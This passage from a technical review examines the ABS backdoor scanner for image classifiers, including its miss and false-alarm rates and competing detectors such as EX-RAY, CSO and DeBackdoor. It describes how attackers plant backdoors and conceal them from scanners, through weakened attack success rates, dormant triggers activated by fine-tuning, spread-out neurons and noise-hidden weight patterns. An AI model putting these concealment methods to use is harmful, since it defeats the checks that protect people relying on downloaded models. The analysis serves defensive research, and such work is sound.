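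### Triggers that differ from picture to picture

The third step of ABS looks for one patch, or one simple transformation, that works on all pictures, so it may be unable to represent a trigger whose pixel changes depend on the picture. The sunset network changes different pixels in every picture, WaNet warps each picture slightly, and LIRA uses a trained network to compute a faint change for each one.

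The first two steps don't have this problem, because they set activations directly without using the trigger's pixels. If one neuron responds to every version of the trigger, its curve still has a peak. Detection then depends on whether some fixed patch or simple filter can also activate that neuron. For example, a neuron that responds to warped outlines might also respond to a small patch of wavy lines. The design of ABS is therefore a reason to expect misses, but it doesn't guarantee them.

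Other scanners can detect these attacks. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) ran DeBackdoor on models backdoored with WaNet or LIRA for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and it detected both attacks at full strength on all three datasets. But DeBackdoor searches for triggers of a type chosen in advance and scores the target label directly, so its success is weak evidence about a scan that has to work through a single neuron.

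*FaceHack* used eight triggers that depend on the face in the picture. Four were filters from the phone app FaceApp, which made a face look older or younger, or added a smile or makeup. The other four were natural expressions, such as a smile or arched eyebrows. The filters changed about 78% to 88% of each picture, and no two faces changed in the same way.

The researchers could not run ABS on these models because the released program worked only on CIFAR, so they argued from its design that it would fail. One reason they gave was that Liu and colleagues had tested no trigger larger than 25% of the picture. But this limit applies to patches, and the Nashville and Gotham filters also change the whole picture. A better reason to expect a miss is that a filter that adds wrinkles or opens a mouth probably needs more than one layer of transformation. The researchers also argued that ABS would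 fail because several neurons were strongly active, but one of them might still be enough.

The third reason *FaceHack* gives is that ABS works only for backdoors that affect all classes. This applies to the FaceApp backdoors, which affected only one person's pictures, but not to the natural-expression backdoors, which worked on everyone. The claim is also too strong, since ABS had found most of the source-specific triggers in the 2019 test. *FaceHack* identifies plausible gaps in the scan but reports no measured case of ABS missing a backdoor.

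### Backdoors that work only part of the time

Many of the facial triggers failed on some pictures. *FaceHack* reports the attack success rate (ASR) of each of the eight triggers at two poisoning rates, and only three of the 16 values are above 88%. The lowest, for a slightly open mouth, is 30%. If a scan had built triggers that worked exactly as well as the real ones, the fixed threshold in the released ABS code would have missed the other 13 backdoors.

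The scan's last step treats a high REASR as proof of a backdoor, so it can miss a backdoor whose trigger fails on some pictures. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker may be satisfied with a trigger that works on 80% of pictures, and left this case to later work. With ten test images, a reconstructed trigger of this kind falls short of the 88% threshold about 62% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 80% or less could flag clean models, because two of the clean CIFAR-10 designs in the 2019 paper had a highest REASR of 80%.

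Attackers can also lower the ASR deliberately. Riaz and Yu start with an ordinary backdoored model and continue training it on correctly labeled pictures that carry the trigger, which gradually weakens the link between the trigger and the target label. They measure the ASR after each pass through the data and stop when it is within a low range chosen beforehand. Accuracy on ordinary pictures remains almost the same.

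They tested four defences on models before and after this treatment: Neural Cleanse, DeBackdoor, STRIP (which checks whether a picture's label stays the same when the picture is heavily disturbed) and FreeEagle (which looks for anomalies in the network's inner representations). All four detected the original backdoors but missed the weakened ones. The table shows one set of results for DeBackdoor, whose score is a continuous version of ASR for the best trigger it found.

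| Dataset | Clean model | Original backdoor | Weakened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Traffic signs | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

Riaz and Yu did not test ABS, although they list it among the defences that rely on strong trigger behaviour. How badly ABS would do depends on where the training weakens the backdoor. If the compromised neuron still raises the target label but responds less to the real trigger, the curve keeps its peak. The scan could then build a stronger pattern than the attacker's and get a REASR well above the ASR. If the training weakens the compromised neuron's effect on the label, the elevation shrinks and no pattern built from that neuron will work well.

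DeBackdoor's scores are indirect evidence for the second possibility. It searches freely for a trigger that works, and the best one it found on the weakened CIFAR-10 model scored only 0.16. If an easy pattern could restore the backdoor, DeBackdoor would probably have found it, unless the pattern was of a type it doesn't search for. ABS would also have to find such a pattern, and it has fewer options because it searches neuron by neuron.

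The relative rule from the 2019 paper compares a candidate with 100 random neurons, so it needs no fixed threshold, but it still needs a clear difference. If REASR differed as little between the two models as DeBackdoor's scores do for traffic signs, the trigger would work on about six of 43 pictures in the weakened model and about four in a clean one.

A backdoor that usually fails can still be useful to an attacker who keeps a copy of the model. The attacker can try many pictures in private and submit only one that works:

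chance that at least one of n pictures works = 1 − (1 − ASR)ⁿ

If the ASR is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 22 pictures has a 90% chance of at least one success. The attacker could also search for an adversarial example, which requires no backdoor. However, Riaz and Yu found that pictures with the trigger needed substantially fewer optimisation steps on the weakened models than on clean ones. The advantage is smaller when the attacker can't choose the exact picture. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't control the angle or light in which a car's camera records it.

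### Backdoors that wait for further training

Many developers build a classifier from a downloaded encoder, a network that someone has already trained on a large general dataset. They fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on their own pictures. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that is dormant in the downloaded encoder and becomes active through this fine-tuning, even if all the developer's pictures are clean.

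The attacker first simulates fine-tuning by several developers and designs a trigger that works on the resulting models. The attacker then trains the encoder on both the backdoor and the task they expect a developer to choose. Finally, they train the encoder to score the target label below some other label whenever the trigger is present. In an experiment with aerial photographs, the average attack success rate was 0.01% before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards. The attacker has to guess the developer's task, and the attack almost disappeared when the developer's images differed too much from the attacker's.

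Every step of ABS assumes that the backdoor is already active. A scan of the downloaded encoder measures the scores of its current labels, which may not include the future target. Even if the target is included, the attacker has trained the network to keep its score low when the trigger is present. Stimulating a neuron directly might still reveal a remaining connection to the target, but the final test would need a pattern that changes the model's answer.

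Scanning again after fine-tuning solves the timing problem. The developer then has plenty of clean pictures, so the scan is no longer limited to one per label. This does not guarantee detection. Jin and colleagues did not test ABS, but Neural Cleanse flagged none of their five models before fine-tuning and one afterwards, and the labels it marked as suspect did not include the true target. DECREE, a detector designed for encoders, flagged none at either stage. CLIP-Inspector flagged all five of the models built on CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and their captions, but it works only on that type of model.

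## What can an attacker who knows the method do?

ABS detects side effects of ordinary backdoor training, such as a single neuron that can raise the target label's score by itself. An attacker who controls the training can try to suppress these side effects by also training the network to resemble a clean one internally. The backdoor may then work just as well and leave less for the scan to find.

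How well attackers can hide a backdoor depends on their access. Someone who only slips poisoned pictures into a training set has little control over how the network stores the backdoor. Someone who trains the network for a customer, or publishes a finished model, can change the training or edit the weights. They can also run the scan before releasing the model and start again if it flags the model.

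An attacker who knows the method may not need to train the classifier in a special way to evade the scan. A patch much larger than the scan's usual size limit lowers REASR, which makes it an obvious choice for anyone who has read the 2019 paper. It is harder to say whether an attacker can also hide the kind of backdoor ABS was built to find.

### Three attacks designed to evade ABS

Liu and colleagues built three adaptive attacks meant to make several neurons share the backdoor. The first makes the neurons in a layer behave alike, so that none stands out. The second keeps the activations on a picture with the trigger close to those on the same picture without it. The third limits the largest difference between these activations.

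The researchers tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with NiN, VGG and ResNet110. Stronger concealment usually made the models less accurate on benign images, so they increased it until accuracy had fallen by more than 3%. For the third attack on NiN and ResNet110, they stopped increasing it because the difference they were trying to reduce was already close to zero. The attack success rate was 100% for every model.

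ABS detected all of these models, but only after Liu and colleagues had it build triggers for the top 40 candidate neurons instead of the top 10.

ABS can find a backdoor even when the trigger hardly changes any activation, because the later layers still have to turn that small change into a different answer. Suppose the trigger in the toy network raises α from 20 to only 21, and the score for "car" rises steeply between these values and then stays high. The scan tries many values of α, so it finds the rise regardless of how much the real trigger changes α.

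If the backdoor was instead spread over small changes in many neurons, the scan might have detected one of them but had difficulty building a pattern that drives that neuron far enough alone. This could explain why ABS needed more candidates, but Liu and colleagues do not report where the successful neurons ranked.

### What the wider search shows

The result shows that this kind of concealment leaves some trace of a backdoor. But the paper doesn't report how many models ABS misses with its usual ten candidates, so the result doesn't establish that ABS withstands these attacks in normal use.

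A defender also can't tell when to widen the search. A model that looks clean after ten candidates may be clean, or the attacker may have pushed the compromised neurons further down the list. A defender who tests more candidates only after a suspicious result will miss a backdoor hidden this way.

Always testing 40 candidates would solve this problem, and it would probably add less than an hour to the scan even for ResNet110.

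False alarms are a bigger obstacle. ABS scores a model by its highest REASR, so every extra candidate raises the chance that a clean model looks backdoored. Suppose each candidate in a clean model has a 1% chance of producing a convincing false trigger, independently of the others. The chance of at least one is then about 10% with ten candidates and 33% with 40. The real increase is probably smaller, because lower-ranked neurons have weaker effects and all candidates share the same test images. But Liu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for 40 candidates.

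The test was also fairly small. The published plots appear to show about 30 models, all variants of three attacks on three networks. A list of 40 might be too short for a large classifier, since the ImageNet models had fewer compromised neurons even without concealment.

The attacks may also have reduced accuracy more than necessary. The plotted VGG models all appear to have an accuracy of 88% or less, whereas the clean VGG models elsewhere in the paper average 92.7%. An attacker with more time to tune the training might achieve the same concealment with a smaller loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks are possible and leave them to future work.

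### Later attacks on the same assumptions

ABS also missed the sunset attack of 2020. It missed Qiu and colleagues' models too, which had weights kept close to those of a clean model but were not designed to defeat ABS.

Other researchers attacked different parts of the method. In *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), Pang, Shen and colleagues studied attacks that optimise the trigger and the model together. They used a reimplemented ABS, so their results don't necessarily apply to Liu's own program. *BELT* (2023) makes a backdoor respond only to close copies of its trigger, which could weaken the third step of ABS because that step usually produces an approximation of the real trigger.

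Attackers can also edit the weights directly. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attacks, including handcrafted backdoors, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2022. Handcrafted backdoors create a path through the network from the trigger to the target label. The ABS argument that gradient descent turns the trigger into a strong feature doesn't apply to them, because the attacker doesn't rely on training to create the backdoor.

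The other attack, by Cao and colleagues (2024), turns one neuron in each layer into an amplifier for the trigger. These neurons are unlikely to activate on ordinary pictures, which helps against defences that only observe activations. But ABS sets activations itself and searches for single neurons that lead to the target label, so it might easily detect an attack that evades other detectors. Eggen and colleagues note that both attacks have only been shown to evade selected defences.

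### Detection without a search for neurons

One response is to stop looking for a compromised neuron. Maximum-margin detection, which Hang Wang and colleagues published in 2024, searches for an input that gives each label the largest possible lead over the others:

margin of a label = its score − the highest score of any other label

The method needs no benign images because the input can be anything, including a picture that looks like noise. It relies on the observation that backdoored networks overfit to the trigger, which should give the target label an unusually large margin. If one label's margin is an outlier, the method reports a backdoor.

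An ordinary label can have a large margin too, if its pictures have very distinctive features. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, try to remove the effect of these features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "bird" has a margin of 9 from its ordinary features, and "car", the target label, has a margin of 10, with 6 from ordinary features and 4 from the trigger. The two margins are too close for "car" to stand out. If the search can't use ordinary features, "bird" drops to about 0 and "car" to about 4, so "car" stands out.

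Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) does this in two steps. It first uses a few clean pictures of each label, usually ten, to learn which inner features the network needs to recognise that label. It then repeats the search for a large margin, with a penalty on inputs that produce features similar to these. Yang and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear classifier, suppressing the ordinary features isolates the trigger's contribution, but in a deep network the penalty does this only approximately.

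The table shows how often each of the two versions detected the backdoor and identified the right target label in tests on attacks that conceal different things.

| What the attack conceals | Maximum-margin detection | With CSO |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the inner features of clean and triggered pictures (the "bypassing" attack) | 0% | 40% |
| The tendency of triggered pictures to form a separate, tight cluster (DRUPE) | 4% | 60% |
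| Effects of a source-specific trigger on pictures from other classes (a "mixed-label" attack) | 40% | 70% |

The 40% in the first row is the share of successful scans out of 50, with ten CIFAR-10 models each scanned five times from different random starting points. If every scan had an independent 40% chance of success, five scans would find a model's backdoor 92% of the time. But if the method succeeded on the same four models every time, repeating the scan would not help. Repetition also increases false alarms. The CSO version wrongly flagged clean CIFAR-10 models in 4% of scans, so five independent scans would have about an 18% chance of flagging a clean model at least once.

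The bypassing attack dates from 2020, four years before maximum-margin detection, so its designers could not have aimed it at this detector. It suppresses much the same side effect as the second and third attacks in the ABS paper. If suppressing that side effect weakens several scans, an attacker may not need to know which one a defender will use. Yang and colleagues did not run ABS, so how well ABS detects the bypassing attack is unknown.

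The mixed-label attack requires only access to the training data. In one ordinary source-specific attack, the trigger also caused 54% of pictures from other classes to be classified as the target label. The mixed-label version reduced this to 25%, while the trigger still worked on 92% of the intended pictures. Detection with CSO fell from 96% to 70%. The trigger's effect on other classes may have helped ABS find most of the source-specific triggers in the 2019 test, but nobody appears to have tested ABS on a mixed-label attack.

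Yang and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to defeat CSO. One reduces the separation between clean and poisoned pictures inside the network, but CSO still detected it in 98% of scans. The other uses part of a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as the target label, so that suppressing dog features should also suppress the trigger. CSO detected this attack in at least 90% of scans, even when the dog's features were clearly visible in the poisoned pictures. Both rates are much higher than the 40% for the bypassing attack, which the paper reports separately in an appendix, so how well CSO resists concealment evidently depends on the attack.

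### A theoretical limit on every scan

Each of these replies could prompt another attack. Cryptographers have studied whether an attacker could end this contest by building a backdoor that no efficient detector can find. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that this is possible, under a standard assumption, for simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights. Two papers from May 2026 describe attempts to extend the result to modern image classifiers, but only one includes a claimed proof.

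In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues consider classifiers that end in fully connected layers with ReLU between them. The earlier part of the network can have any design, and the researchers tested convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. Their backdoor is a faint pattern in the weights of the final layers, covered by random noise.

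The proof assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection is hard. Suppose a statistician receives many lists of 512 random numbers. Either all the numbers are independent, or about 22 of the 512 positions vary together slightly. The covariance, which describes how the numbers vary together, is then one of the following:

independent numbers: I

hidden pattern: I + θ × v vᵀ

Here I is the covariance of independent numbers with equal variance, v is a hidden direction that involves only a few positions, and θ is the amount of extra variance along v. Checking a known direction is easy, but there are about 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 positions out of 512. Some methods are faster than trying them all and work when θ is large. The assumption is that for a small enough θ, no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no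 faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

Nobody has proved this assumption. The main evidence for it is that an efficient solution would also solve the planted clique problem, the problem of determining whether a large random network contains a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other. Computer scientists widely believe this is infeasible when the group is smaller than the square root of the number of points in the network.

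The link to backdoors is a proof by contradiction. Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a clean model whose weights carry the same kind of noise but no hidden pattern. Suppose an efficient detector could tell these two models apart. Someone could then scale the lists from the statistical problem and add them to the weights of a clean model. Independent lists would produce the noisy clean model, and lists with a hidden pattern would produce the backdoored one. The detector would therefore solve the statistical problem efficiently, which the assumption rules out.

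This argument applies to any efficient program that examines the model, including ABS, Neural Cleanse, maximum-margin detection and any practical scan that stimulates groups of neurons. If ABS flagged 5% of the noisy clean models, for example, it could flag at most slightly more than 5% of the backdoored ones. Finer sampling or a longer candidate list would not help. The limit covers only backdoors built in this way, so scans can still detect backdoors made by less careful attackers.

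### How far the limit reaches in practice

The theorem describes what happens as the layers become wider, but it gives no maximum detection rate for a network of a particular size. In the experiments, the noisy clean models and the backdoored models were not always hard to tell apart. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the noisy clean models averaged 86.8% accuracy (standard deviation 0.6 percentage points), and the backdoored models averaged 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3). A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could separate most of them by measuring it. The Vision Transformers lost at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on average, so this test would be much less useful for them.

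Choudhary and colleagues also tested the existing detectors Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE (which searches for triggers in the network's inner features) and UNICORN (which searches both the picture and the inner features), but not ABS. For each detector, they subtracted the share of noisy clean models it flagged from the share of backdoored models it flagged. The difference averaged 0.12, where 1 would be perfect detection. If each comparison used ten models of each kind, random guessing could produce a similar average.

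The comparison with noisy clean models is the most disputed part of the argument. Choudhary and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the noise changes almost none of the clean model's answers, and argue that a sound detector must therefore accept the noisy model as clean. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training would not produce such a model. A model repository could in principle reject every model with suspicious noise in its weights, without knowing which ones have a backdoor. This would wrongly reject clean models with added noise, but honest developers may publish few of them. The proof doesn't rule out such a policy, and whether the noise is recognisable in real trained weights is a separate question. Eggen and colleagues also point out that the proof relies on ReLU, which many newer networks don't use.

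The researchers' own attack strengthens a direction that the network already uses to distinguish two classes. To detect it, a user would have to tell whether the weights come from the unknown distribution of clean trained networks or from a slightly altered distribution. The researchers conjecture that no practical test can do this when the user has no clean model for comparison, but they say they have no proof.

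Eggen and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, using ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images. The average attack success rate was between 85% and 100%, and Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors. This is weak evidence for the conjecture, because each backdoor worked on one source class, while Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that works on all classes. They did not test ABS either.

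In some cases the altered weights added little to the attack. For one pair of tissue types, the trigger redirected 96% of pictures in the clean Vision Transformer and 100% in the backdoored one. When a trigger already works on the clean model, it is close to an adversarial example, and the change in the weights is only a small part of the danger. In a case involving blood cells, however, the share of redirected pictures rose from 0% in the clean model to 89% in the backdoored one.

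## Why does the scan sometimes accuse clean models?

ABS reports a backdoor when it finds a pattern that makes the network give many kinds of pictures the same label. Ordinary training can create such a pattern without an attacker. If most pictures of a category share a distinctive part, the network may learn to rely on that part alone, and pasting it onto other pictures can then change their labels. In both cases, the scan finds one neuron with a high peak for one label and a small pattern that activates it.

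### Antlers as a trigger

Liu and colleagues found that a natural feature can act as a trigger in clean CIFAR-10 models. Most deer in that dataset have antlers, and some networks associated this feature with the deer label so strongly that ABS reconstructed a "trigger" resembling antlers. Stamping the pattern on images of other things made the networks classify most of those images as deer.

Among 20 clean CIFAR-10 models of each design, the highest REASR was 80% for NiN and VGG and 60% for the two ResNets. Two of the VGG models reached 80%, but most scored below 65%. On traffic signs, also with 20 clean models of each design, the highest scores were between 33% and 65%. The only clean ImageNet model scanned scored 20%, which isn't comparable with the highest of 20 scores.

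The 2019 paper's relative rule does not stop the scan from accusing a clean model that has a neuron responding to antlers, because that neuron would stand out from 100 random neurons just as a compromised one does.

### Where the confounding argument fails

ABS relies on the reconstruction step to rule out benign neurons, because confounding should prevent a pattern from raising one benign neuron's activation without affecting other neurons. In the handwritten-digit example, no picture raised the benign neuron's activation above 1.8, which was too low to affect the label.

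That network had a backdoor, so the example does not show what happens in a clean one. Also, 1.8 is only the highest value among existing pictures. The reconstruction can use any pixel values inside the mask, and Liu and colleagues do not report how far an optimised pattern could raise that neuron's activation.

Liu and colleagues do report such figures for other models. In the NiN models for CIFAR-10, ABS increased the activation of compromised neurons by about 102 times its original value, but that of the other candidates by at most about 8 times. For VGG the gap was much smaller, at 11 times against 6. These averages support the argument, but they sorted the neurons by REASR first, and candidates for which the reconstruction failed would probably show smaller increases.

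The argument is weakest for a feature like antlers. They appear in most deer pictures and in few others, so training could give them their own neuron for much the same reason it could give one to an attacker's sticker. Such a neuron may share few inputs with its neighbours.

A clean model can also fail the scan when confounding is strong. The cost function penalises changes in the other neurons but does not forbid them, and the final test counts only how many pictures change label. A pattern that raises several deer neurons together can therefore produce a high REASR without isolating the candidate neuron.

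### Two suspicious downloads

Two of the 30 models that Liu and colleagues downloaded from a public collection had a REASR above 85%. The age classifier scored 88.1%, and a gender classifier labelled 85.9% of the test faces female when they carried the reconstructed pattern. The researchers did not know the history of either model.

The age result is more unusual, since it was far above those of the other age classifiers, more than half of which scored 26% or less. The model was also less accurate than the others, at 71.2% compared with an average of 75.3%, and Liu and colleagues call it "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". But low accuracy is poor evidence of a backdoor, because most of their own backdoored models were about as accurate as clean ones. A badly trained model that leans towards one age group would also be easier to push into predicting that group.

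The gender classifier's score of 85.9% is not much higher than the 83% and 80% of two other classifiers. A classifier with only two labels also has a high baseline. The paper does not mention leaving women out of the 1,000 test faces. If half of them were women whom the model already labelled correctly, a pattern with no effect would score 50%, and a score of 85.9% would mean the pattern changed the label of about 72% of the men.

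Nobody has established whether either model contains a backdoor, so the two results can't be classed as correct detections or false alarms, or counted towards either kind of error rate.

### One threshold, two kinds of error

Raising the REASR threshold can avoid flagging clean models with strong natural features, but it also makes the scan miss backdoored models whose triggers it reconstructed imperfectly. In the 2019 results for CIFAR-10, the highest clean score is 80% and the lowest backdoored score is 90%. If ABS used ten test pictures, as the scores suggest, that gap is a single picture.

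The table compares two hypothetical models as the threshold rises. The clean model has an antler-like pattern that works on 80% of all pictures, and the backdoored model has a reconstructed trigger that works on 90%. Both calculations assume ten independent test pictures.

| Pictures that must change label | Chance of accusing the clean model | Chance of clearing the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
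| 8 of 10 | 68% | 7% |
| 9 of 10 | 38% | 26% |
| 10 of 10 | 11% | 65% |

The 88% threshold in the released code corresponds to the middle row. With 1,000 test pictures, a threshold of 85% would almost always classify both models correctly. More pictures do not help when a natural pattern works at least as well as a reconstructed trigger. For example, the bomb trigger on the traffic-sign detector reached only 77%, which is lower than the antler patterns. A user could set a separate threshold for each dataset, but would need a collection of clean models.

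A better search may make the overlap worse. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 20 clean CIFAR-10 models for patches by raising the target label's score directly rather than through one neuron. They built each patch from 100 pictures and tried it on the whole test set. The best patch for each model worked on between 76% and 96% of the pictures, and in 13 of the 20 models it worked on more than 88%. ABS may therefore give clean models low scores partly because its search is limited. Its competition version, which also raises the target label's score directly, might find more of these patterns.

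Enlarging the permitted trigger has a similar effect. The 2019 paper tested different size limits only on backdoored models, but *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which has the same first author, tested them on clean ones too. It used models from round 2 of the TrojAI competition, where the patches covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. With the limit set at 3,200 pixels to allow for the largest patches, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

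Clean TrojAI models are particularly prone to false accusations because many of their classes look alike. The pictures show invented traffic signs, and in one clean model the two confused signs were both blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS produced a patch resembling that symbol. The version of ABS in these tests also looked for patterns that turn one class into another, and these are easier to find than a pattern that works on every class. In round 4 the defender had only two to five pictures per class, instead of the earlier 10 to 20, so the scan could more easily find a pattern that happened to work on all of them.

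Other scanners also flag clean models. Neural Cleanse flagged 332 of the 552 clean models in round 2. *Advancing Security in AI Systems* (2024) attributes many false alarms from two others, TABOR and DLTND, to small natural features that behave like triggers.

### EX-RAY: comparing the trigger with the natural difference

Liu and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a scanner could check whether the reconstructed trigger already appears in benign images of the target label. EX-RAY makes a similar check inside the network. It takes a trigger that ABS has built to make the model classify images of a victim class V as a target class T, and tests whether the trigger consists of the features that already distinguish T from V.

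EX-RAY first searches one late layer for the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes, meaning that swapping these neurons' activations between a picture of V and a picture of T also swaps the labels. This gives a mask with a value for each neuron from 0 (no swap) to 1 (full swap). EX-RAY then computes a second mask in the same way between plain pictures of V and the same pictures with the trigger.

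The exchange has to work in both directions because a pattern can change a label either by adding features of T or by covering up features of V. A search that only copied activations from T to V would miss the features of V whose removal can change the label.

EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural if the two masks overlap enough:

sum of min(M₁, M₂) > 0.8 × the smaller of (sum of M₁) and (sum of M₂)

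M₁ is the mask for the two classes, M₂ is the mask for the trigger, and min takes the smaller value for each neuron. For example, if M₁ is (1, 0.8, 0, 0) in a layer of four neurons, a trigger with the mask (0.9, 0.8, 0, 0.1) has an overlap of 1.7. This exceeds the limit of 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44, so the trigger counts as natural. A trigger with the mask (0.1, 0, 1, 0.9) has an overlap of 0.1, which suggests that somebody planted it.

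Because the search for masks is partly random, two masks can differ even if they have the same effect. EX-RAY therefore also tests each mask in place of the other and classifies the trigger as natural if the labels still change as intended in more than 80% of cases. If every trigger found in a model is natural, EX-RAY classifies the model as clean.

Liu, Shen and colleagues added this check to ABS and ran it on models from three TrojAI rounds. The attackers' triggers were coloured polygons or Instagram filters.

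| TrojAI round and trigger | Clean models flagged by ABS | Clean models flagged with EX-RAY | Backdoored models found by ABS | Backdoored models found with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 218 of 552 | 19 | 254 of 276 | 198 |
| Round 2, filter | 293 of 552 | 32 | 260 of 276 | 204 |
| Round 3, polygon | 208 of 504 | 46 | 235 of 252 | 200 |
| Round 3, filter | 334 of 504 | 39 | 213 of 252 | 149 |
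| Round 4, polygon | 355 of 504 | 53 | 137 of 143 | 105 |
| Round 4, filter | 376 of 504 | 46 | 331 of 361 | 242 |

EX-RAY removed between 78% and 91% of the false alarms on these models, but it also lost 15% to 30% of the backdoors that ABS had found. The ranges in the paper's summary extend to 100% of false alarms removed and 0% of backdoors lost, but those extremes come from a separate test on 24 ImageNet models, only seven of which had a backdoor.

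ABS alone flagged between 40% and 75% of the clean models, far more than the 2019 results suggest. Liu, Shen and colleagues chose generous size limits so that ABS would miss few backdoors and EX-RAY would have many false alarms to remove. They set those limits by studying the same models, so the figures may be somewhat better than a user would get on new models.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose one in 100 downloaded models had a backdoor, and both scans performed as they did on round 2 polygons. ABS alone would flag about 400 of every 1,000 models, nine of which would have backdoors. That is probably more than a user could investigate. With EX-RAY, it would flag about 41, a number a user could investigate, and seven of those would have backdoors.

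Tuning EX-RAY still involves a tradeoff between missed backdoors and false alarms. On round 2 polygons, raising the size limit from 900 to 1,600 pixels found 12 more backdoored models but flagged 27 more clean ones. Moving the comparison from the second-to-last convolutional layer to the last reduced false alarms from 19 to 6, but it also reduced the number of backdoors found from 198 to 141.

EX-RAY's individual mistakes follow from its method. In one clean model, two signs were so similar that an almost arbitrary smudge made the model classify one as the other. The smudge did not resemble the difference between the signs, so EX-RAY flagged it as an attacker's trigger. In a backdoored model, two signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural.

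An attacker could try to cause this second mistake by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class. Liu, Shen and colleagues tested a related attack, which trains the network so that pictures with the trigger produce the same internal activations as real pictures of the target class. At the attack's strongest usable setting, ABS with EX-RAY still detected the backdoored model but also flagged 13 of 20 clean ones. The attack can't alter clean models, so the extra false alarms presumably came from loosening the check until it detected the backdoor. The attack also reduced the backdoored model's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

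### Is an exploitable clean model a false alarm?

If the scan flags a clean model because an antler patch makes it classify aeroplanes as deer, the alarm is false for a user checking for tampering but correct for a user checking whether a stranger could fool the model with a sticker. If the pattern works on the ten scanned pictures but fails on new ones, the alarm is false for both users.

Liu, Shen and colleagues argued in 2021 that scanners should not report natural patterns. They compared backdoor scanners to virus scanners, which need a low rate of false warnings, and considered it unfair to blame a model's creator for the resemblance between two species of bird. The distinction also matters to users, who should discard a tampered model but can keep using one with natural weaknesses if they take some care.

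All six of them also co-wrote the 2022 study by Tao and colleagues, which defines a backdoor without regard to its origin. Under that definition, a model has a backdoor if it is accurate on ordinary pictures and some fixed transformation sends most pictures of a class to another label without changing what a person would see in them. Tao and colleagues compare this to ordinary software, where a security hole is just as dangerous if a programmer left it by accident. In a clean ImageNet classifier, they found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that sent 93.82% of 50,000 pictures to one label. An attacker with a copy of the model could find and use that patch without poisoning anything.

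Tao and colleagues report 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models, including some that process text or program code. ABS found 53 such backdoors and Neural Cleanse found 24. The total of 315 depends on a broad definition of a backdoor. One type replaces half of the picture with half of one from another class, and it worked almost every time on the CIFAR-10 models. Tao and colleagues call this unsurprising, and few users would regard it as a security hole.

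Under the broad definition, all 56 models had at least one natural backdoor, so a scanner that found every backdoor would flag every model, which wouldn't help a user choose between them. Reporting how small a pattern can be and how often it works would be more useful than a yes-or-no verdict.

The issue remained open when the TrojAI programme ended. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes "natural trojans" that models acquire by learning wrong shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. According to the report, attackers could exploit these natural trojans, which blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. The report adds that some of the methods developed to find backdoors can also help to find and fix such flaws.

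Researchers also disagree about how well retraining can remove natural patterns. In 2021, Liu, Shen and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to ignore the patterns a scan had found. The smallest working pattern then grew from 19 to 97 pixels on average in the backdoored models, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy. Tao and colleagues had more success with a method that keeps generating new patches during retraining. On one clean network, it reduced the success rate of the best patch from 95% to 27%, while accuracy fell by two percentage points.

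A user can investigate where a pattern came from by trying it on other models trained on the same data. Tao and colleagues built patterns that worked on three clean CIFAR-10 models at once, then tried them on other clean models with different designs. Most of the patterns worked on more than 70% of the pictures, and the weaker ones worked on about half. An attacker's trigger should normally fail on a model the attacker never touched, unless the attacker poisoned the shared dataset or picked a natural pattern as the trigger. Failure on other models is less informative, because a pattern built from a single model may exploit a quirk of that model alone.

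## How often do these scans miss backdoors?

The miss rate of a scan is the share of backdoored models that it declares clean:

miss rate = backdoored models declared clean / all backdoored models scanned

To measure how often a scan misses backdoors, a tester needs the scan to label many models as clean or backdoored, and has to know which of them have a backdoor. Few tests of ABS meet these conditions, and their results range from missing almost no backdoors to missing all of them.

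### The original evaluation

In 2019, Liu and colleagues scanned 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, covering seven network designs and six datasets. They trained 170 of the backdoored models themselves and took the other seven from earlier papers. The 170 included nine ImageNet models and 23 models for each of seven combinations of network and dataset. Each set of 23 had one model for each of five patches and two filters at each of three poisoning rates, plus two models with faint whole-picture triggers. The team used only a 50% poisoning rate for those two because such triggers rarely worked at lower rates. As far as they knew, most earlier defences had been tested on fewer than ten models.

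Most of the published REASR scores are 100%, and all but one are at least 90%. The exception is the traffic-sign detector with the bomb trigger, which scored 77%, far above its clean counterpart but below the 88% threshold.

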